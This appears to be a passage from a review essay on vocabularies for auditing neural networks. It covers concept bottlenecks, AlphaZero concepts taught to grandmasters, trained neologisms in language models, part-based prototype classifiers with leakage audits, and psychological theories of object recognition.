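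To look for this in a network, the researchers train three small models on its activity. A concept bottleneck model provides a direction for each known concept, a sparse autoencoder provides candidates for the hidden ones, and an unrestricted classifier shows which directions matter for the task. The researchers then compare the directions, weighting them by how much each one changes the classifier's output on inputs where that output is uncertain. In 50 simulations of a round Earth and a flat one, this weighting was needed to distinguish the two. The weighted score was higher for the round Earth (p = 0.0054), but a score based on the plain angles between directions showed no significant difference (p = 0.118). In further simulations, frustration made concept bottleneck models less accurate but did not affect the accuracy of an unrestricted classifier.

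The researchers then tried two real tasks. The first was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, with positive and negative sentiment as the known concepts and the intensity of sentiment as the hidden one. The second was to tell gulls from terns in CUB, with white upperparts and a gull-like shape as the known concepts and a solid wing pattern as the hidden one. In both tasks, frustration between the two known concepts fell when the researchers added the hidden concept to the model. But the evidence is thin, because the p-value was 0.0488, just under the usual limit of 0.05, and it came from ten rounds of training on overlapping data.

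Parisini and colleagues also knew what the hidden concept was, since they had withheld it themselves. They showed that a gap in the list leaves traces, but not that someone could work out from those traces what was missing. All the missing concepts had ordinary names. The flatworlder needs the word "depth", which English already has, so the example supports the case for longer lists of human concepts at least as well as the case for new words.

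### Whether there is anything to name

Using either part names or new words presupposes that a network contains separate things to name. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, questions how far this is true. It distinguishes a weak hypothesis, that networks represent some or many of the features they use as directions in their activity, from a strong one, that they represent all or nearly all of them this way. It separately discusses the assumption that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand on its own. If the strong hypothesis and this assumption both hold, a large enough catalogue of directions would describe the whole model, and someone could check the model for safety by going through the entries.

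The essay presents the weak hypothesis as well supported. But a catalogue can always be made finer. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with three values for colour and three for shape. Six entries, one for each value, describe this completely, but a sparse autoencoder with spare capacity may learn nine, one for each combination. With enough capacity, it could learn one for every training example. The catalogue alone doesn't show which version corresponds to what the network does. The nine entries could still help an auditor test the network on each combination, but they would be a poor guide to how it would treat a new colour.

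Some parts of a computation may also have no meaning outside it. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a count, and the count is not a property of anything in the input. A person has to understand the program to understand the count. An auditor who tries to interpret a similar part of a model from the images that activate it most will either fail or, worse, arrive at a false interpretation.

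The most serious difficulty concerns knowledge that has no explicit representation. The essay's idea of tacit representation comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. AlphaZero, a system that learned chess by playing against itself, may choose one move over another because that move had a better average result in a long search through possible continuations. The system as a whole tacitly represents that the move is better, but perhaps no part of it holds the reason.

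If a network's directions correspond to human concepts, existing words will do. If they are real units of the computation but correspond to nothing people have thought of, Hewitt and colleagues are right that auditors need new words. If much of what the network knows is tacit, neither existing nor new words can describe all of it. An auditor could still search for a particular worrying feature and sometimes find it, because that requires only the weak hypothesis to be true. To report that the network contains no such feature, the auditor would need something close to the strong hypothesis to be true.

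### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess is a good place to look for concepts that only a machine has, because AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to people.

AlphaZero combines a network that evaluates positions and suggests moves with a search that explores how the game might continue. The researchers compared the line of play it chose with lines it considered and rejected. They assumed that it preferred the chosen line because of some concept, and that the concept appears as a direction v in the network's activity. They then looked for the sparsest v that satisfied

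v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ is the network's activity t moves into the chosen line and z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same point in a rejected one. For concepts that a plan avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality runs the other way. To find difficult material, they used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.

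The researchers then filtered the candidate concepts twice. First, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that did badly on a concept, trained it on positions that exemplified the concept, and tested it on new ones. They kept only concepts that it learned better from these examples than from random positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. Second, they collected 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from games between strong human players. They kept a concept only if the patterns of activity from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than those from the human games, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

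Four of the world's best players took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and calculations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
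|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but each test had only 12 or 16 puzzles. The percentages amount to about 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 out of 52 after, and the fourth player's gain was a single puzzle. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the later puzzles may have been easier, and they describe no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a later puzzle on the same concept. But players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, so the scores may understate what they learned.

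The players' comments complicate the case for new words. In one puzzle, AlphaZero used a bishop to provoke the opponent into advancing a pawn, then withdrew the bishop. The grandmaster had chosen the natural developing move, but after seeing the solution called AlphaZero's idea clever and explained, in ordinary chess vocabulary, that the advanced pawn would serve as a "hook" for an attack. Schut and colleagues note that people already play provocative bishop moves, and think the novelty may lie in a queen sacrifice that the pawn's advance makes possible several moves later. They suspect that AlphaZero differs from people partly in when it treats a concept as relevant. It seems readier to set aside the rules of thumb that human players learn about king safety and the value of pieces.

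Nobody coined a word during the study. The researchers used puzzles to avoid needing one, and relied on the players to generalise from them. The results suggest that experts can learn something from a machine's concepts when researchers have selected those concepts for teachability. But the players learned it from examples, and then described it in words they already had.

### Training a new word

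Hewitt and colleagues did coin words, though for language models. Such a model first turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers called an embedding. To add a word, the researchers give it a new embedding and leave every other number in the model fixed. They then train the embedding on requests that contain the new word, each paired with a response that shows the intended concept and one that doesn't. Training makes the first kind of response more likely. Since nothing else changes, the model behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

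One word in the position paper was meant to teach people a concept that the machine uses. The researchers had Gemma, a small language model from Google, write several answers to each question and score them. They then trained the word, "good-M", on the best and worst answers. Gemma wrote an effusive recipe when asked for an "extremely good-M" tiramisu recipe, and refused to answer when asked for one that was "extremely not good-M". It often gave refusals its lowest scores. Average scores for the two kinds of request differed only modestly, at 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, but people could still learn something from the word about Gemma's standards.

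In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a larger scale. They trained words for seven simple concepts, such as short answers, flattery and wrong answers, using 700 questions for each. When they asked the model what the words meant, it could often define them, although its training had included no definitions. It described the word for wrong answers as standing for "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

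A model may invent a description of its own behaviour, so the researchers checked the descriptions with what they call plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in the request with the model's definition and measured whether the responses changed in the same way. In the table, 0% means the model's normal behaviour and 100% means behaviour like that in the training examples.

| Concept | New word | Model's definition | Best one-word synonym |
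|---|---|---|---|
| Short text | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long text | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The definitions did well on the whole, but they were not Gemma's work alone. Gemma answered twelve questions about each word, and a stronger model, Gemini, turned the answers into an instruction. Gemini could therefore have picked up on Gemma's behavior in the answers as well as what Gemma reported. The researchers suspect this happened with the word for frequent use of "like", because Gemma's answers were full of "like".

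In an early trial, the researchers trained a new word to produce single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for one-word synonyms. One was "lack". A "lack answer" means nothing in particular to a person, but adding "Give me a lack answer" to a question cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also cut Gemini's median response from 37 sentences to 4, even though Gemini had never seen the new word. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms.

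Some of the other synonyms may partly reflect the word an embedding started from instead of what it learned. Each new embedding starts as a copy of an existing word's. The word for frequent use of "like" started from "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The word for short text started from "accurate", and its synonyms were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The plug-in test is needed because synonyms may be left over from the starting word in this way. The synonyms for the "like" word failed the test, with none closing more than 5% of the gap.

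Most of these experiments used new words to teach the model concepts that people already understand, such as brevity and flattery, which is easier than teaching people the model's concepts. The least familiar concept was "likely", which stood for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with a trained word for them and 28% of the time with only five examples in the prompt. People could use the word to ask for a property that they would struggle to recognise, but they didn't learn to recognise it.

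### A word that nobody can explain

The main objection to the proposal is that people can use a new word without understanding it. Suppose an auditor reports that a classifier identifies gulls by their "blick", and can say only that blick is whatever a certain direction in the ninth layer tracks. The auditor is being honest and avoids falsely suggesting that the network looks at beaks. But nobody can dispute whether a gull has blick, or cover it up in a test photograph, as they could with a number plate.

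Hewitt and colleagues partly anticipate this in their position paper. They accept that referring to a concept is different from understanding it, and they ask for "proximity", a term from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's theory of education. A new word should stand for something just beyond what people now understand, which they could grasp with help. They also propose to judge a word by whether people can do something useful with it, such as asking for answers that are good-M but short. They admit that this doesn't settle whether the word faithfully reflects the model's own concept.

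That kind of usefulness is too low a standard for an audit. "Lack" is useful because it reliably shortens answers, but anyone who took it at its ordinary meaning would misunderstand what the model was doing. An auditor also needs to recognise new cases. To test this with blick, one could show people gulls that score high and low on the direction, then ask them to sort photographs they haven't seen. If they could do it, they would have learned the concept as the grandmasters did, even without a definition. They could then look for blick in places where it shouldn't matter, and might discover that it was the glare of the sea. If they couldn't sort the photographs, the word would name the direction without helping them recognise what it represents.

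The two outcomes leave new words with a narrower role than Hewitt and colleagues give them. When people learn to sort by blick and realise that it is glare, they no longer need the new word, because "glare" is clearer. When they can't learn it, the word is of little help to them. New words are worth keeping in the cases between, where people can recognise something reliably but can describe it only at length. No experiment has yet shown how common such cases are in vision networks. Even so, a provisional label like "beak-M" takes almost no effort to use, and it avoids assuming too early that the model's feature matches the human concept of a beak.

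## The case for building models that decide by parts

An auditor who labels a unit "beak-M" is guessing at what a finished network does. Proponents of the third position avoid this guess by building a classifier that works in terms of parts, since an ordinary one may not. It scores the head, the wing and every other part separately, adds up the scores for each class, and chooses the class with the highest total. A report that the head contributed six points and the wing four is therefore a record of the calculation.

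This only works if the head's score comes from the head, which has proved harder to arrange than it sounds.

### Adding up resemblances

Most models of this kind descend from ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues designed to imitate how birdwatchers justify an identification (*This Looks Like That*, 2018). *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a typical explanation, in which the model identifies a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head and wing bars look like those of a prototypical one.

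ProtoPNet begins as an ordinary convolutional network, which turns a photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of vectors. It also stores ten more vectors for each class, called prototypes, which makes 2,000 for the 200 species in CUB. The network compares each prototype p with the vector z at every position in the grid and converts the distance between them into a similarity score:

similarity = log [(‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε)],

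where ε is a tiny number that keeps the score finite. A squared distance of 1 gives a score of about 0.7, and a squared distance of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Only the best score for each prototype counts, and the place where it occurred becomes the highlighted region in the explanation. The network then multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results for each class. A class's own prototypes start with a weight of 1 and all the others with −0.5. A later stage of training pushes the negative weights towards zero, so that decisions rest mainly on resemblance to the predicted species.

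Because a learned vector has no picture attached to it, Chen and colleagues replace every prototype during training with the nearest vector from a training photograph of the same species, so that people can look at the patch it came from. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head had a similarity score of 6.499 with a prototypical head, and the wing had a score of 4.392 with a prototypical wing. On CUB, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 points less accurate than the same networks without prototypes, and with two of the six networks it was more accurate.

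Later models keep the sum and change how the prototypes work. ProtoViT, from *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (Ma, Donnelly and colleagues, 2024), splits each prototype into several pieces and matches them to neighbouring patches, so the region can change shape with the bird's pose. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) simplifies training by fixing the prototypes in advance as mutually perpendicular directions and making them compete for each position in the grid. *Beyond Patches* (Alehdaghi, Bhattacharya and colleagues) cites Biederman's theory as an inspiration for PCMNet, which first divides the object into parts that it learns to find without labels. But PCMNet also uses features from outside those parts to decide, so the parts alone don't account for its answers.

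### Evidence from outside the box

In these explanations, "looks like" means that two vectors are close, which doesn't guarantee that two patches look alike to a person. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) added noise too faint to see to photographs of birds. ProtoPNet matched a prototypical head to a bird's stomach with a very high score, but still classified the species correctly. In a second experiment, they applied JPEG compression to the images of half the species before training. When they tested the network on uncompressed photographs of those species, its similarity scores dropped sharply, although people could barely see a difference. The highlighted regions didn't show that compression mattered. The first experiment needed carefully designed noise, but anyone who collects images from several sources could create the second problem by accident.

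The box people see can also mislead them about where the evidence is, because each position in ProtoPNet's grid draws on a wider area of the photograph than the box covers. In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) changed only pixels outside the box, choosing changes that would lower the prototype's score as much as possible. The score fell by 24% on average, and accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%. These drops are close to a worst case, and the fairly simple remedy of training ProtoPNet on photographs with random areas covered reduced the fall in score to 5% and slightly raised accuracy on unaltered photographs. OPAL's highlighted patches should be read with the same caution, since they are also positions in a convolutional network's final grid, scaled up to the size of the photograph.

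This problem is worse in vision transformers, because attention mixes information from the rest of the bird into the features at the beak. In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) measured how much this happens within one object. They trained simple classifiers to predict attributes, such as wing colour, from the features of a single part. They defined part specificity as the classifiers' performance with the right part minus their performance with the wrong parts. If the head's features predict wing colour as well as the wing's features do, part specificity is zero.

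Low specificity might only reflect correlations between the parts themselves, because birds with blue heads often have blue wings. Aniraj and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with attention confined to one part at a time in every layer. With the transformer DINOv3, specificity rose from 0.019 to 0.070 on birds and from 0.036 to 0.266 on faces. Across the seven networks they tested both ways, it rose 1.2- to 3.7-fold on birds and 4- to 15-fold on faces. Correlations between the parts can't explain the increase, because they were the same in both measurements.

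They also tested a transformer trained on chest X-rays. In 53% of cases with ordinary features, and 62% with separated parts, the part that best predicted a condition overlapped with the area radiologists had outlined. Any overlap counted, so in many of the remaining cases the best evidence for a disease seemed to come from outside the diseased area.

### The isolation audit

Tomczyk and colleagues tested what happens to part-based classifiers when this leakage stops. In their isolation audit, they run each region through the transformer alone, deleting the tokens of all other patches so that attention can't draw on the rest of the picture. Psychologists do something similar when they ask people to recognise a nose or a mouth on its own.

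They audited three prototype classifiers and two methods that divide the object into discovered parts, PDiscoFormer and one by Zhu and colleagues. A sixth method, *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023), already encodes its regions separately. It selects groups of patches in each image, classifies each group by itself and adds up the weighted results. The table gives accuracy on CUB, with ProtoPNet running on a transformer instead of its original convolutional network.

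| Method | Original | Each region alone | Retrained on isolated regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues' method | 89.2% | 56.6% | 80.3% |
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| Sum-of-Parts | 80.5% | 75.5% | 87.9% |

Accuracy fell by 33 points for the first two methods, by 40 and 48 for the next two, and by 82 for ProtoViT, which brought it close to chance. It fell by only 5 points for Sum-of-Parts.

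ProtoViT's collapse probably has more than one cause. Before matching patches to prototypes, it subtracts the class token, a summary of the whole image, from each patch's token. When a region is processed in isolation, the class token summarises only that region, so the subtraction produces something unlike what the prototypes learned to match. The choice of regions also matters, since ProtoViT reached 44.8% when Tomczyk and colleagues gave it the parts from their own model. They take this as evidence that their procedure works properly, but it also means the 82 points don't measure leakage alone.

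#### Two measures of leakage

The audit also measures leakage in the image itself. Let eₙ(x) be the evidence that a model reports for region n in image x. Let xₙ be the image with everything except region n removed, and x₋ₙ the image with only region n removed. "Removed" means replaced with the image's mean colour, a blurred copy or noise. Then

cross-part conflation = Σ |eₙ(xₙ) − eₙ(x)| / Σ |eₙ(x)|

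retained evidence = Σ |eₙ(x₋ₙ)| / Σ |eₙ(x)|

Conflation is the share of a region's evidence that changes when the rest of the picture is hidden. Retained evidence is the share that remains when the region itself is hidden. Suppose a model assigns 6 points of evidence to the head and 4 to the wing. If the head gets 5 points when only the head is visible, and the wing gets 2 when only the wing is visible, conflation is (1 + 2) / 10, or 30%. If the head still gets 5 points when the head is hidden, and the wing still gets 3 when the wing is hidden, retained evidence is (5 + 3) / 10, or 80%.

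In the examples that Tomczyk and colleagues illustrate, existing models kept 75 to 95% of their evidence for a part after the mean colour replaced that part. Over 200 test images and all three kinds of replacement, the five part-based and prototype methods kept between 62 and 108% on average. A value above 100% means the evidence for a part grew after the part was replaced. The methods' conflation ranged from 8 to 52%.

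With hidden areas replaced by the mean colour, ProtoViT kept 82% of a region's evidence when only that region was hidden. Tomczyk and colleagues say that retained evidence must come from the rest of the image. But when everything except the region was hidden, the evidence changed by only 10%. The region and its surroundings may carry the same information. Alternatively, ProtoViT may give every region a high score whatever it contains and choose between species on small differences, in which case much of the 82% would be a constant and no evidence would have leaked from the surroundings. Either way, the reported score is a poor guide to what the region contributed.

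#### Unusual inputs

A transformer trained on whole photographs has never had to classify a lone wing. Its accuracy might therefore fall because the input is unfamiliar, rather than because it has lost evidence from the rest of the photograph. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found this problem in convolutional networks. When they blacked out patches of photographs, ResNet-50 began to answer "crossword puzzle" or "maze", apparently in response to the black squares. When they deleted the same patches' tokens from a vision transformer, it mostly kept its answer or gave a related one. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports the same contrast. Deleting tokens, as Tomczyk and colleagues did, is therefore the safer method. But a photograph with scattered gaps is still much closer to a normal input than a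 single part is.

They answer the objection mainly with the retraining control in the last column of the table. They retrained the final layers of each method on isolated regions, so that these were no longer unfamiliar. PDiscoFormer regained 29 of the 33 points it had lost, and Zhu and colleagues' method regained 24 of 33. Most of the original loss for these two methods occurred because the models had not learned to use parts in isolation; the parts contained nearly enough information to name the bird. ProtoPNet regained only 12 of 40 points, ProtoPFormer 7 of 48 and ProtoViT 15 of 82, so unfamiliarity seems to explain much less of their losses. They might have recovered more if the earlier layers had also been retrained.

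Retraining can change more than how well a model tolerates isolation. On a dataset of aircraft, PDiscoFormer scored 50.6% originally and 84.7% after retraining. Isolation can't add information, so the gain must have another cause. A retrained model is also a new model, so its success isn't evidence of what the old one used. The control shows what each design could do without leakage, but not how much of any one method's original drop came from leakage.

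### An exact sum over parts and pairs

The remedy that Tomczyk and colleagues propose is a classifier called IsoPartFormer, which works in isolation from the start:

1. It divides the object into six parts, which it has learned to find without annotations. Every patch of the object belongs to one part, and all classes share the same six.
2. It runs the patches of each part through the transformer alone, with positions measured from that part's own centre.
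3. For each of the 15 possible pairs, it takes the tokens of both parts shortly before the end and runs them together through the last four of the transformer's 40 layers.
4. It compares every part and every pair with a learned prototype for each class, and adds up the results.

IsoPartFormer includes pairs of parts because some evidence depends on a combination. Suppose only one species has both a red head and a white wing, so its score should be 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. Each part alone should score 0, but then adding the two scores gives 0 even when both are present. You et al. prove a general version of this for models that add up single features, and show that models that add up suitable groups of features can avoid the error. IsoPartFormer's pairs cover combinations of two parts, but it would still miss a clue that required three.

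The scores for a class are

part k: s × wₖ × (cos − 1)

pair: (s′ / number of pairs) × (cos − 1)

where cos measures how closely the part or pair matches the prototype (1 is a perfect match), wₖ is the share of the object that the part covers, and s and s′ are learned numbers. No score can be above zero, so each one is a penalty for a mismatch.

In an invented example, a bird has three parts, s = 10 and s′ = 6. If the tail covers 30% of the bird and matches the cliff swallow prototype with a cosine of 0.9, it scores 10 × 0.3 × (0.9 − 1) = −0.3. If the head and tail as a pair match with a cosine of 0.8, the pair scores (6 / 3) × (0.8 − 1) = −0.4. The remaining scores follow in the same way from other invented cosines.

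| Term | Cliff swallow | Barn swallow | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | −0.2 | −0.8 | +0.6 |
| Wing | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Tail | −0.3 | −1.5 | +1.2 |
| Head and wing | −0.2 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Head and tail | −0.4 | −1.0 | +0.6 |
| Wing and tail | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Total | −2.7 | −5.3 | +2.6 |

The model classifies the image as a cliff swallow by a margin of 2.6, and the tail contributes more to that margin than any other part. If an auditor covers the tail without changing how the image is divided into parts, only the three terms that involve the tail can change. The other three still add up to a margin of 1.0 for cliff swallow. In a model with leakage, covering the tail could change all six terms.

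#### How well it works

IsoPartFormer's conflation is zero by design. Its retained evidence was 6% with the mean colour and 19% with blurring, presumably because a blurred wing keeps some of its colour. When Tomczyk and colleagues left attention unrestricted in the same model with the same parts, conflation rose to 20% and retained evidence to 86%. This result is better evidence that attention causes the leakage than the comparison with other methods, which differ from IsoPartFormer in many ways.

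They also compared the contribution each model assigned to a part with the actual effect of removing that part. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings match perfectly, was 0.94 for IsoPartFormer and at most 0.34 for the other methods. IsoPartFormer's high figure was expected, because removing a part can affect only that part's own terms. The low figures are more surprising, because people read those models' scores as predictions of what removing a part would do. Sum-of-Parts scored only 0.04 despite its low leakage, perhaps because its groups of patches can overlap, so removing one leaves similar evidence in another.

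The researchers also replaced one part of a bird, car or other object with the same part from a different class. Across the datasets of closely related classes, the new part's term pointed to its own class in 57 to 80% of cases and to the original class in at most 0.5%.

On CUB, IsoPartFormer reached 91.9%, compared with 92.6% for the same model with full attention. Across three datasets and two sizes of transformer, isolation lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 points. Tomczyk and colleagues conclude that a model can pass their audit without sacrificing accuracy, and on average over 11 datasets IsoPartFormer did beat the best of the leaky methods, by 94.3% to 93.7%. But it used a larger transformer than those methods did, and with one of the same size it averaged 93.0%, so isolation does seem to reduce accuracy slightly. Part of the gap may come from useful context, since IsoPartFormer receives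 only the object, while a leaky classifier can also use the water around a ship.

### The right place but an unknown property

Isolation guarantees which region the evidence came from, but not what the evidence was. If the head's term is high, something in the head region matched the prototype. That could be the shape of the beak, glare, or traces of JPEG compression, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment. An auditor who reports that "the model recognised the beak" still has to check this, for example by changing only the beak's shape.

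Even the guarantee about place has a small gap, because IsoPartFormer finds its parts using features of the whole image, so a part's outline could carry some information from elsewhere. You et al. consider this possible in their own model and test whether the shapes of their groups reveal the answer. The effect is probably slight in IsoPartFormer. When Tomczyk et al. swapped one part, the terms of the others changed by at most 0.044.

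The designers also decide how many parts there are, and nothing forces the parts to match human ones. With six parts to a bird, a single part might contain the beak, the eyes and the throat, and the role of the beak alone could not then be read from the model's output. DisParQ, with its much longer list, has the opposite problem of splitting one human part among several. IsoPartFormer scored 67.8 out of 100 for how consistently its parts covered the same region in different photographs, which was the best result of any method tested but still leaves a good deal of variation. Someone also has to look at the parts and name them, and those names may be wrong even if the model's arithmetic is exact.

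The model also has little part-whole structure. It measures positions from each part's own centre, so a pair's score does not directly encode where the two parts lie relative to each other. A head above a wing and a head below it could receive the same score. Whether this matters depends on how much networks gain from the arrangement of parts.

For many auditors, though, the main limitation is that they have to inspect a classifier that already exists. Carretero and colleagues describe methods that attach prototypes to a trained classifier without changing its predictions, but these methods can use only the features it has already learned. If attention has mixed information from different parts, the prototypes will mix it too. An auditor also can't assume that other classifiers built on the same transformer make decisions the way IsoPartFormer does. Before any fine-tuning, isolating the parts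 lowered IsoPartFormer's accuracy on CUB by only 0.7 points, so the transformer can extract enough from separate parts to identify most birds, but another classifier built on it may rely on something else. A hospital that wanted explanations of this kind would have to replace its diagnostic network, and the explanations would apply only to the replacement.

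## Whether people recognise objects by parts or by stored views

Some of the support for part vocabularies comes from psychology. Hinton and the PCMNet paper both appeal to the idea that people recognise objects by their parts. If people instead compare what they see with stored views of whole objects, part names may only be a convenient way to describe recognition afterwards. Psychologists spent much of the 1990s trying to decide between these accounts, mostly by showing people objects from unfamiliar angles.

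### From edges to geons

Biederman (1987), in *Recognition-by-Components*, compares seeing an object with hearing a word. English needs only about 44 speech sounds, because they combine in so many ways, and listeners can tell them apart without fine judgements. Biederman proposes that vision uses a similar alphabet of simple solids, the geons, and that recognition goes roughly as follows:

1. The visual system finds edges, where brightness, colour or texture changes sharply, and so reduces the image to something like a line drawing.
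2. It picks out properties of those edges that survive a change of viewpoint.
3. At the same time, it cuts the drawing into regions where the outline turns sharply inwards.
4. It matches each region with a geon.
5. It compares the geons and their arrangement with arrangements in memory. A partial match can be enough.

The second step does most to explain how people could recognise an object from a new angle. A straight edge looks straight from every angle, while a curved edge looks straight from only a few. The visual system can therefore treat a straight line in the image as a straight edge in the world and almost never be wrong. Biederman lists five properties of this kind: whether edges are straight, curved, parallel or symmetrical, and whether they end at the same point. He calls them nonaccidental because an accident of viewpoint rarely produces them. Lengths and angles in the image,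 by contrast, change as the object turns.

The rule for cutting is based on the fact that two convex shapes nearly always meet in an inward crease when they join, which the vision researchers Donald Hoffman and Whitman Richards called transversality. An inward crease is therefore a good sign of a join, even on an object the viewer has never seen. Biederman drew a nonsense object and found that people agreed almost unanimously on where its parts began and ended. The rule is less useful where there is no crease. A sharpened pencil is a cylinder that runs smoothly into a cone, so Biederman has to place the cut where the parallel edges start to converge, which he admits is a much weaker cue. Similarly, field guides name a bird's breast and belly separately, although there is no crease between them.

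A geon is the solid that a flat shape leaves behind as it sweeps along a line. The shape can have straight or curved edges, and it can be symmetrical in two ways, in one way or not at all. As it moves, it can stay the same size, grow, or grow and then shrink. The line can be straight or curved. These options give 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36 geons. For example, a circle moving along a straight line leaves a cylinder if it stays the same size and a lemon shape if it grows and then shrinks.

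The geons alone don't identify an object. An arc joined to the side of a cylinder makes a cup, and the same arc joined to the top makes a pail. Biederman proposes that people store a structural description, which consists of the geons and relations such as "above", "larger than" and "joined at the long side". He counts 57.6 ways for one geon to relate to another. The number isn't whole because he estimates that "above", "below" and "beside" apply to only 80% of objects. Two geons can then form 36 × 36 × 57.6, or about 75,000, different objects, and three can form 154 million. He estimates, generously, that people can readily tell apart perhaps 30,000 kinds of object. If those are spread fairly evenly among the possibilities, two or three geons should usually be enough to identify an object.

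### Pictures with pieces missing

Biederman and his colleagues tested this prediction with line drawings of 36 common objects, which needed between two and nine components to look complete. Forty-eight people saw each picture for a tenth of a second and named the object as fast as they could. Some pictures showed only a few components, usually the largest, such as an aeroplane's fuselage and two wings. People correctly named objects that needed six or nine components almost 90% of the time when shown only three or four. They took no longer to name complete drawings of complicated objects than drawings of simple ones, which counts against the idea that people trace the outline bit by bit.

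This shows that a few well-chosen components are enough for recognition, but not that people represent them as components, since a fuselage with two wings also resembles a stored picture of an aeroplane.

A second experiment is harder to explain in that way. The researchers erased stretches of line from 35 drawings in one of two ways. In the recoverable versions, the gaps fell where viewers could mentally join the remaining lines into the original components. In the nonrecoverable versions, the gaps fell at the creases, so the remaining lines seemed to continue from one component into the next, as when the handle of a cup ran into its back rim. The median error rate for the nonrecoverable drawings was 100%. Even people who had seen the intact drawings beforehand and had five seconds to look failed on more than 60% of them. With the recoverable versions, people made 65% errors when they had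 a tenth of a second to look, but named the objects accurately when they had longer.

Corners carry a lot of information about shape, so the damage might have come from losing them. In a follow-up, the researchers erased lines either at the corners or between them, without creating false joins. When they removed 65% of the lines and showed the drawings for a tenth of a second, the error rate was 54% with the corners missing and 31% with the corners intact. When people saw the drawings for three quarters of a second, it was below 10% in both cases. False joins therefore seem to prevent recognition altogether, while missing corners only slow it down. This is good evidence that people group lines into pieces before they recognise an object.

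Biederman states that none of the experiments tested the particular set of 36 geons, or even whether the number of components has a limit, so they are not evidence for that set. He also leaves open whether people recover solids at all or recognise objects from flat image features in the right relations.

The theory is about how people tell a chair from an elephant at a first quick glance, which is a narrower scope than people sometimes assume when they cite it. When Biederman counted object categories in a dictionary, he left out "wood thrush" because people couldn't readily tell one from a sparrow. Classifiers trained on CUB have to make this kind of distinction. *Recognizing Depth-Rotated Objects* (Biederman, 2001), a later defence of the theory, argues that people tell similar birds in a field guide apart by nonaccidental properties of small regions. That would support describing a bird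 by whether its beak is straight or curved, but probably not by its plumage. Colour and texture have only a secondary role in the theory, and in Biederman's experiments people named line drawings about as fast as colour photographs, even for objects with a typical colour, such as bananas.

### From shapes to names

Geons are geometric parts, while the parts in an auditor's vocabulary are semantic. The two often coincide in everyday objects, and the psychologists Barbara Tversky and Kathleen Hemenway suggested an explanation in 1984. People describe objects by their parts, and things that share an everyday name, such as chairs, tend to share parts in similar arrangements. Named parts also tend to have functions. A cup's handle, for example, has a recognisable shape and is where a person holds the cup.

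The account has exceptions even among birds. A penguin is a bird but shares few parts with a robin, and people are likely to call it a penguin before they call it a bird.

Biederman regards the link with language as a major advantage of structural descriptions. Someone who glances at one of his invented objects can say at once that it is a vertical cylinder on a tilted wedge, and can explain how it differs from a similar object whose cylinder is curved. A stored view doesn't come with such a description. But the ease of describing an object is weak evidence about how people recognised it. They might recognise a cup by comparing it with a stored view, and look for the handle only when someone asks what makes it a cup. An auditor who writes that a network "recognised the beak" could also be giving a description after the fact.

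### Comparing images with stored views

The rival account does without solids. Bülthoff, Edelman and Tarr (1994), in *How are three-dimensional objects represented in the brain?*, argue that people store several views of an object, each of them largely two-dimensional, and recognise a new image by how close it comes to those views. This is view-based recognition. In the model they favour, an image x is a list of measurements, such as the positions of corners. Each stored view vᵢ responds most strongly to an exact match and more weakly as the difference grows, following a bell-shaped Gaussian curve. The model adds up the responses:

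f(x) = w₁ exp(−‖x − v₁‖² / 2σ²) + w₂ exp(−‖x − v₂‖² / 2σ²) + …

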